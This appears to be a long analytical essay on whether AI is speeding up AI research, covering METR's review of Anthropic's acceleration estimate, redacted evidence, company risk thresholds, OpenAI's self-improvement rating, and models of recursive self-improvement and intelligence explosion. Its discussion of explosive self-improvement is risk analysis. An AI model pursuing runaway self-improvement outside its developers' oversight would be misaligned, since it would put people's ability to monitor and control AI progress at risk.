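METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence that wasn't in the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in the fields that mattered most, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists a confidential supplement from Anthropic, which included an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs of acceleration. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

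Some of this evidence exists only for released models. If an unreleased model automated a field of research, customers couldn't report it because they wouldn't have the model. METR recommended that Anthropic run larger and more detailed surveys and publish other measures that would give earlier warning.

### Anthropic's claim in August

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covers February to July. It rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a security blog. The company's best task-based tests had saturated, so it could no longer point to many tasks that its models failed.

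According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

This compares Anthropic today with an imaginary version of itself that has no AI tools. One could also compare the company with its own past, as METR later did. The two comparisons give the same answer only if nothing besides AI has changed the pace of research, but companies also hire people, buy chips and discover better methods.

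### What METR had access to

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to a list quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also saw internal surveys, counts of code and spending on agents, and held about fifteen interviews. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide information it considered too sensitive.

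METR is more independent than a paid consultant, but it relies on the companies it evaluates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Two Anthropic researchers also collected and analyzed data for the assessment. They were probably the best people to ask, but METR therefore did not produce all the evidence itself.

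METR does not seem to have set out to find a large acceleration. It wrote that one would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both.

### How METR reached 1.9

METR's main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index over time. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have gained 1.9 times as many points a year since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of online comments that includes several redrawn versions of the graph, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. That implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

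The interval mainly reflects how far individual models fall from the two lines. It doesn't cover doubts about whether the index measures the right abilities or whether October 2025 is the right breakpoint. METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Others on the team disagreed.

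The graph included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Including unreleased models raised the estimate, which is one reason METR's figure is higher than the figures Anthropic published with two of its models that autumn.

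| Estimate | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | The same work without AI | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 | Its earlier pace | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Its earlier pace | About 1.7 |
| METR, from the index | Before October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from all its evidence | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
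| dprkay, allowing for a jump at one model | Before that model | 1.63 or 1.69 |

All of these estimates of the acceleration are well below the twelvefold gains that staff reported for themselves, and most of them overlap. But several use the same index and many of the same models, so the estimates are not independent confirmations of each other.

The choice of index matters too. The forecaster Benjamin Todd couldn't get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. If he is right, Anthropic's index is closer to the skills that speed up AI research, but it also favours whatever Anthropic trains its models to do best.

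METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Naam makes the same complaint about benchmarks in general. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated growth in models' practical abilities.

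### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power over time, which raises their scores. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, it should add roughly the same number of points every year, and the graph will remain a straight line. Computing power would make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures on the computing power used for training and was confident that faster growth had not caused the acceleration.

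Several other explanations remain possible. METR's public report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers. According to dprkay, one of them ranked staff growth first among the causes and another ranked it in the top two. A third favoured a factor unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. We can use this figure to compare METR's result with Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not doubled its speed. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and other causes account for a fifth of it, or 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes it 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast. Anthropic's claim could therefore have been right even though its models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

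The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments. Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. In the second half of 2024, the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast as before. OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, drove that change, while Anthropic's own trend stayed the same until its rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents for the change at OpenAI, because agents weren't good enough in 2024.

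Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the earlier change in METR's time horizon and a mathematics index as well as in Epoch's own index.

OpenAI's recent record gives nostalgebraist some further support. If coding agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, we might expect a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily. But OpenAI's index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's estimate for the industry, though this comparison is too rough to be conclusive. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the break occurred. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has kept the pace high since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

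The staff polls are also inconclusive. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless finds that a figure of about that size is roughly what a doubling would require. Her calculation has three steps:

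1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which is what we get if methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3.
2. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or between 4 and 9 times.
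3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, the uplift has to keep growing, so she puts today's requirement at about 10.

The agreement between 10 and 12 depends heavily on these assumptions. Under Greenblatt's simpler formula, which raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, a twelvefold uplift would make research almost four times as fast. The polls would then be far too high to fit METR's estimate. Because a reasonable change of formula can remove the agreement, the polls add little to the evidence from the index.

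The polls and the index don't show that AI was doing the research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Would public models show the change?

Anyone can test a released model, so confirming a change in public models requires much less trust in the company. Commentators disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration is visible in public models. nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 break in Epoch's ordinary index. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

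Mythos Preview was the first of a new family of Anthropic models above its Opus line. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model, describes the model as about half a year's normal progress in two months. At the old rate of 15 points a year, that is a one-off gain of about 5 points beyond the trend. Subtracting those 5 points from the 29 gained in the latest year leaves 24, which is still about 1.6 times the old rate. A jump therefore explains some of the acceleration but probably not all of it.

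dprkay reaches a similar answer by fitting lines to the graph. Allowing for a jump at Mythos gives a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to learn to use it, gives 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the pace has only recently reached about twice the old one, and was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

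The internal models may add less information than you'd expect from how many there are. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Much of the new information probably comes from Model 4, and a line that depends on one recent model could change considerably when the next one is added.

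On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's evaluations of public models and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. This gives the claim some support from models that outsiders can use, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's own pace has doubled, or why.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR, in a review published alongside the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. The reviewers had seen more of Anthropic's case than the public had, because Anthropic gave them a private version of its August report.

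Anthropic had already moved closer to this view. In the same week, it filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so Anthropic had reason to choose these words carefully. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to disclose any risk that might materialise, so the statement is only moderate evidence that Anthropic was close to crossing the threshold.

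Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. As she summarises Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Expecting that pace also counts, even if Anthropic hasn't observed it yet.

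Whether she is right depends on how we read the policy and the estimate:

- METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone can't show whether the pace is above or below 2.
- The figure of 1.9 is an average over a year. If the pace was 1.5 times the old rate in the first half, it must have been about 2.3 times in the second. On dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic could therefore be past the threshold now even though the yearly average falls short.
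- METR's baseline may not be the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, 29 points would be only 1.6 times as fast.
- AI may have to account for the whole doubling, or merely for much of it. If AI causes 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's share alone amounted to a doubling.

Cotra's reading seems reasonable, especially since the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. The public evidence more strongly supports a weaker claim, that by October 2026 Anthropic was close enough to a twofold acceleration that nobody could rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

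A company that applies its own threshold may interpret it in the way that suits the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a laboratory that crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a commitment has little value if the company can drop it in such cases.

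### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any removals, to say which findings depended on the missing material, and to state its main conclusions about risk freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

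Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including an account of where the company stood against its policy.

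His reason is plausible, because competitors would want to know how a company doubled its pace. But it doesn't justify every redaction equally. A description of a training method could help a rival, but the percentage of the acceleration that came from hiring probably wouldn't help much. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions were of each kind.

Mowshowitz infers that METR's unpublished case is stronger than the one it could publish, and thinks Congress should demand the full report. That may be right about the amount of evidence, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR's overall judgement therefore deserves some weight beyond the index, but the hidden evidence might not remove the doubt. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more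 than is ideal.

### A procedure for the next claim

The same checks should work for other companies and thresholds:

1. **Write the claim out in full.** It should name what has changed, by how much, compared with what, and because of what. "AI has doubled our research speed" is incomplete until the company says whether it means compared with last year or compared with working without AI today.
2. **Find out who measured it.** An outside reviewer is better than the company alone, but it matters who supplied the data, who did the analysis and who could remove findings.
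3. **List the models and their dates.** Use the date when training finished, where possible. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it in July, then finishes the next in July and releases it in September. Six months of progress will appear to have taken two, although research hasn't sped up.
4. **Move the baseline.** Repeat the calculation with an earlier or later starting date. If a reasonable change reverses the answer, nobody has yet shown that the company crossed the threshold.
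5. **Separate the published evidence from the withheld evidence.** Note which conclusions would survive if the withheld part turned out to be weak.
6. **Look for the change in public models.** If the company says its advantage is still internal, estimate when models with that advantage should reach customers, and check again then.
7. **Ask what each rival explanation predicts.** A one-off jump should leave later models rising at the old rate. If AI tools are responsible, other companies that use them as heavily should also speed up.
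8. **Compare the margin with the error.** A measured tenfold acceleration would clear a twofold threshold even if it were wrong by a factor of three. A measured 1.9-fold acceleration can't settle the question even if the error is small.

### OpenAI's High rating

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, a level it defines as comparable to giving every researcher an extra engineer. This is a claim about how much the model helps researchers, so it needs different evidence from a claim that progress has doubled.

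OpenAI made the rating itself. Before the week of the release, the main public account of AI's role in OpenAI's research was its September report, whose task-success figures ended in July. Outsiders therefore had little chance to examine recent evidence before customers had the model.

The most direct evidence OpenAI has published is the poll in which 27 of 28 researchers chose the newest internal model over an engineer's help. The sample is small, but if it were a random sample of OpenAI's researchers, we could be fairly confident that at least 82% of them would give the same answer. Chance is therefore a smaller concern than how OpenAI chose the 28. The poll also recorded only preferences and didn't measure the model's effect on the company's research.

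The success rates on real tasks are harder to interpret. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and a very capable engineer would presumably complete many more. But most researchers were running several agents at once, and an engineer can't work on several projects at once. The figures also come from whichever agents staff were using, on tasks they chose to delegate, and not from a controlled test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

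An outside evaluator could fill some of the gap now that the model is public. It could give one group of researchers GPT-6.2 Astra and another an engineer and a 2024 model, assign both the same projects at random, and compare the results. This would be expensive, but it would test the High level much more directly than another benchmark. It would not reproduce OpenAI's private tools or large supply of chips, so the trial might understate the model's value inside the company.

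Even if the rating is correct, it implies only a modest acceleration. Suppose an extra engineer for every researcher doubled the company's research labour. This overstates the gain, since an engineer can't do all of a researcher's job. On Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast with the same number of chips. OpenAI's index is rising at about 1.2 times the earlier industry rate, which is compatible with that. On the same formula, the Critical level's pace of five times would require about 19 times as much labour, so a model can be High and still be far from Critical.

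## Judging whether faster research will keep getting faster

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are far apart, and how soon a company gets from one to the other depends on whether faster research produces models that speed up the next round of research even more. If it does, a milestone in automated research brings all the later ones closer. If each round adds less than the one before, the milestone raises the pace once, much as a large order of chips would.

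### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person would be able to design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The conclusion needs another premise. Suppose a machine builds a successor that is 10% better, which builds one 5% better, which builds one 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says the missing premise concerns the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself.

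### A model with one number

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate those returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI does all AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed. All progress must then come from software, which here includes training methods, data and ways of using a model.

Better software lets the same chips do more research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

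Suppose *r* is 1.2. For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last. But after each doubling, the AI researchers get twice as much done on the same chips, so the next doubling takes only 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, times as long, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

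The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month, as in Eth and Davidson's examples:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months. That can't happen, because *r* must fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of the chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability, so progress could continue far past that level before it slowed.

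Progress can also be fast for a while when the feedback loop is fading. With *r* at 0.8, software would improve more than a hundredfold in the first year. With *r* at 0.7, it would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, including the gains from better and more numerous chips. The systems making the thirtyfold or hundredfold gains would already be able to do all AI research.

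Eth and Davidson also expect a one-off jump in speed at full automation, whatever the value of *r*. The chips that trained a model can run a huge number of copies of it, so the research workforce would suddenly grow. They estimate that software now doubles about every six months and guess that it might then double every month or two. What happens after the jump depends on *r*.

### What *r* might be

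Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

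Eth and Davidson estimate a higher *r* for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. They warn that this estimate is especially shaky.

They then adjust the figures for AI. The true value could be up to twice as high because improvements in training combine with other improvements, such as better prompting. It could be twice as high again because most of these studies measure savings in computing power but not new abilities. This takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips grew throughout the periods the studies cover but doesn't grow in the model.

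Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and each is large enough to change whether the loop fades or explodes. The final range includes both outcomes. On the table's assumptions, a thousandfold gain could take three months or 85 years. The estimate therefore gives planners reason to take an explosion seriously, but little help in deciding whether or when to expect one.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

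AI had not taken over all the research by 2026, but a weaker loop already existed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether it was strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and chips stop growing. Their estimate, from September, multiplies three links:

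- **From research effort to better algorithms.** They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. This is the same as setting *r* to 1.
- **From better algorithms to more capable models.** A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's capabilities index.
- **From more capable models to research effort.** This is the link they know least about.

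For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached that threshold if switching models made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual return by starting from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's best model at that time, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below break-even. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true return may be even lower. They also think the return has been rising.

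The calculation has some loose joints. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead, so the two halves of the sum describe different models. The pace of algorithmic progress matters even more. We can express the strength of the loop as a single number, where 1 is break-even, and see how it changes with other published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite:

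| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Strength if AI has doubled researchers' output | Strength if AI has quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Most combinations give a value well below 1, but combining the fastest estimate of progress with the fourfold uplift gives one above it. The finding that the loop could not yet sustain itself is therefore more likely right than wrong, but not secure. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the authors described the calibration as a very loose first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fade, found none overwhelming, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

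Newer evidence from Anthropic doesn't clearly change the result. If the recent doubling in staff members' guesses about their own speed took four months, and Anthropic's index rose at 29 points a year, the return was about 7% per index point. Staff polls are weak evidence, but even these very high guesses don't imply that the loop had reached break-even.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a closely related condition, which a system meets when an improvement in research ability adds more to future research than the growing difficulty of research takes away. This threshold isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence. A company could therefore build the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI has planned for 2028 and still be below break-even, or pass break-even before it has one.

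### A weak loop can still double the pace

A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up research considerably. Suppose a company hires staff and buys chips at a steady rate, which by itself would improve its algorithms at a steady rate. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, the company improves its algorithms twice as fast as it would without the loop. It can keep up this pace only while its staff and chips keep growing.

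METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. A loop well below break-even could produce that speedup, and the pace would then level off. A loop with a strength of 0.8, still below break-even, would eventually give a fivefold pace. OpenAI could therefore reach the acceleration in its Critical level without a self-sustaining loop, although the closer the strength is to 1, the longer the pace would take to level off.

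The gain can also be temporary if AI speeds up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. One of their examples is the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already gets 50% of the performance a chip can deliver, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would speed up for a time and then slow down, unless AI also began to improve something with more room for improvement.

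They expect AI to bring the largest early gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer cheaply, such as making a trained model run faster. Testing a new network design is slower and more expensive. A company could therefore report very large improvements on cheaply checked tasks while its overall pace of research barely changed.

### Adding money, chips and data

Besides the software loop, there is one that runs through revenue. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. In April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their method.

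The loops reinforce each other, so the whole system can accelerate even if no single loop could do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues add up three terms: one for the software loop, one for a loop in which revenue pays for more training compute and data, and one for a loop in which revenue pays for more computing power for research. Acceleration sustains itself if the sum is more than 1. With the software loop at 0.56, the other two would have to supply more than 0.44 between them.

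Nobody has measured those two well. They are probably small so far across the economy, since about nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives in a recent survey reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They are easier to see at a single AI company, because its revenue can grow quickly even if national output doesn't. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors fund most of their spending because of what they expect the models to earn later. This funding lets the loop start before customers have paid for it, but the loop could stop suddenly if investors lose confidence.

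Cunningham and colleagues left these terms out of their estimate because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Including them would have lowered the 15% threshold.

### Whether chips will hold research back

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. AI companies already use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and the final training of its released models took 10%.

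On Greenblatt's formula, if each experiment still needs as much compute as before, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only about 46% (2^0.55 is about 1.46). Progress would then speed up only if *r* were above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. That threshold falls within the range of 1 to 4 that Eth and Davidson gave before lowering it to account for limited compute for experiments. But if better software also halves the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1.

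So the objection depends on whether experiments would need less computing power as software improves. Eth and Davidson think they would, because they expect AI researchers to catch bugs before a test begins, stop a test once the answer is clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

The strongest evidence against continued acceleration is that pre-training methods have improved faster in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, found that they improved by about 1.5 times a year in small runs and 2.5 times in the largest. If many of the best ideas work only in ever larger runs, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually be unable to do runs large enough to use them. Small experiments would also be a worse guide to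 large ones. But companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips and were looking for such methods. AI researchers who knew their supply was fixed might look for other methods and make just as much progress.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate from data how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a shortage of chips is more likely to limit the size of an acceleration than to prevent one. Local opposition could slow that growth. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

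### How long each round takes

A new model also takes time to train, and AI researchers can't use it until it is trained, however many of them there are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of such loops, shows that progress can reach infinity only if the time per loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. It concludes that recent economic models overstate how easily this can happen.

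Progress can be faster than exponential without capability ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first multiplies capability by two, the next by four, then by eight and by sixteen. After a year, capability is 1,024 times its starting level, and it remains finite on every later date. For nearly any practical decision, this would be as alarming as growth that reached infinity.

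Eth and Davidson also expect the training time to shrink. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems right for an explosion lasting a year or more, but much less certain for one lasting a few weeks.

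### Harder ideas and jobs that resist automation

Economists have found, in industries from farming to semiconductors, that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. People sometimes conclude that research can't keep speeding up, but *r* already accounts for this growing difficulty. Even with an *r* of 2, each doubling of software takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. Research gets harder in every row of the first table, but in some rows the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

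A better version of the objection is that AI could run out of ideas sooner than people would. If AI is good at finding many small improvements, it may use them up quickly and then need a kind of insight that it lacks. Past estimates of *r* can't rule this out, because they measure research done by people.

Jobs that resist automation are a separate problem, because the formula for *r* applies only once AI does everything. Until then, the work people still do slows the process, and the feedback loop weakens as the rest of the work speeds up. Judging which experiments to run has looked like the hardest job to automate, but recent evidence suggests that AI is getting better at it. In tests by Anthropic, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, choosing the better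 option in a test is easier than setting a laboratory's direction for a year, and people at OpenAI supplied most of the central ideas behind its recent models.

### Learning from customers

Another objection is that models improve through contact with the world, so a laboratory can't get far ahead by itself. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, argues that the difficulties of deploying models are structural and don't disappear when model development speeds up. Companies need customers to adopt their models, and that takes time.

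Deployment brings in money, as well as data about what people want done and where models fail. If most progress comes from better data, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued, losing the data from deployment would be a serious handicap. Cunningham and colleagues think that some gains from better data, such as those from filtering pre-training text, can happen only once. They are more hopeful about data for later training, because AI could help design the practice tasks.

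The objection is weakest for AI research, the ability that matters most to the loop. A company that uses its own models for research gets daily feedback on their research ability from its own expert staff. It gets much less feedback on their ability to do nursing or run a shop. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for an acceleration in algorithms depends only on the narrow ones. Research could therefore speed up a great deal while models remained mediocre at many ordinary jobs. That gap might not last, though, because a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with every job.

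### Whether the pace has kept rising

Naam objects that the predicted acceleration isn't visible in real work. A compounding loop should have made progress faster and faster through 2026, but time horizons on OpenAI's own tasks fell behind the forecasts of rapid progress. The modest acceleration in OpenAI's capabilities index is consistent with this objection.

Research effort grew enormously in the meantime. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. When an input grows that much and output hardly changes, either the input added little or something else offset its effect.

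The main reply to Naam is that models released in the autumn depend partly on research from before the surge, so their scores could not fully reflect it. Anthropic's clearer acceleration also counts against Naam's argument, though it could be the single step up that nostalgebraist describes.

Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that a strong loop was running at OpenAI by mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027. The loop's strength depends on how useful the current models are for research, so a loop that was too weak with one generation may be strong enough with the next.

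### Telling a one-off gain from a compounding one

A steeper line on a capabilities index could reflect either a one-off gain or a compounding one. After a one-off gain, the line stays straight at its new slope or bends back towards the old one, whereas with a compounding gain it keeps getting steeper. Staff and chips are growing too, so a forecaster has to allow for them. The clearest test would come if their growth slowed, because a self-sustaining feedback loop would keep accelerating while a weaker one would fade.

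A more direct approach is to measure the link that Cunningham and colleagues know least about. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, current evaluations don't show how much an improvement in research ability speeds up later AI development. A company could find out by randomly assigning teams its newest model or an older one for the same kind of project. The effect of a one-point difference between models would be hard to detect in such a trial. With models five points apart, the threshold of 15% per point compounds to a doubling of research output, which would be easy to detect. If the gain per point rose with each new pair of models, the loop would be getting stronger.

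Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled their researchers, their computing power, or both. If doubling researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power is not yet much of a limit. Knowing which parts of research AI is improving would also help. Gains that spread from code optimisation to training methods and network design are more likely to last, because those areas have more room for improvement.

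None of this would give a quick answer if the loop were barely above break-even. Suppose AI does all the research, software doubles in six months at first, and *r* is 1.2. The first three doublings take 16 months in total, and the fourth takes 4.2 months instead of six. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so a change of that size could easily go undetected. If *r* were 2, the fourth doubling would take only about two months and the acceleration would be obvious, but the next three doublings would then take less than four months in total.

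## Estimating how soon public effects follow

Even if research inside a company speeds up sharply, people outside may not notice the effects for years. The only direct evidence about how long this takes comes from earlier milestones. Each delay in this table runs from the internal result to the first large effect, though for some rows another person might reasonably choose a different effect or none.

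| Milestone | Internal result | Outsiders knew | First large effect | Delay | What informed people expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | December 1938 | January 1939 | Atomic bombs, August 1945 | 6 years 8 months | Many physicists thought a bomb was impossible or a job for the next generation |
| ImageNet result | By September 2012 | October 2012 | Mass-market photo search, 2013 | Under a year | Most vision researchers doubted neural networks |
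| AlphaGo | October 2015 | January 2016 | China's national AI plan, July 2017, if AlphaGo helped prompt it | 21 months | Many thought a win over a top player was about ten years away |
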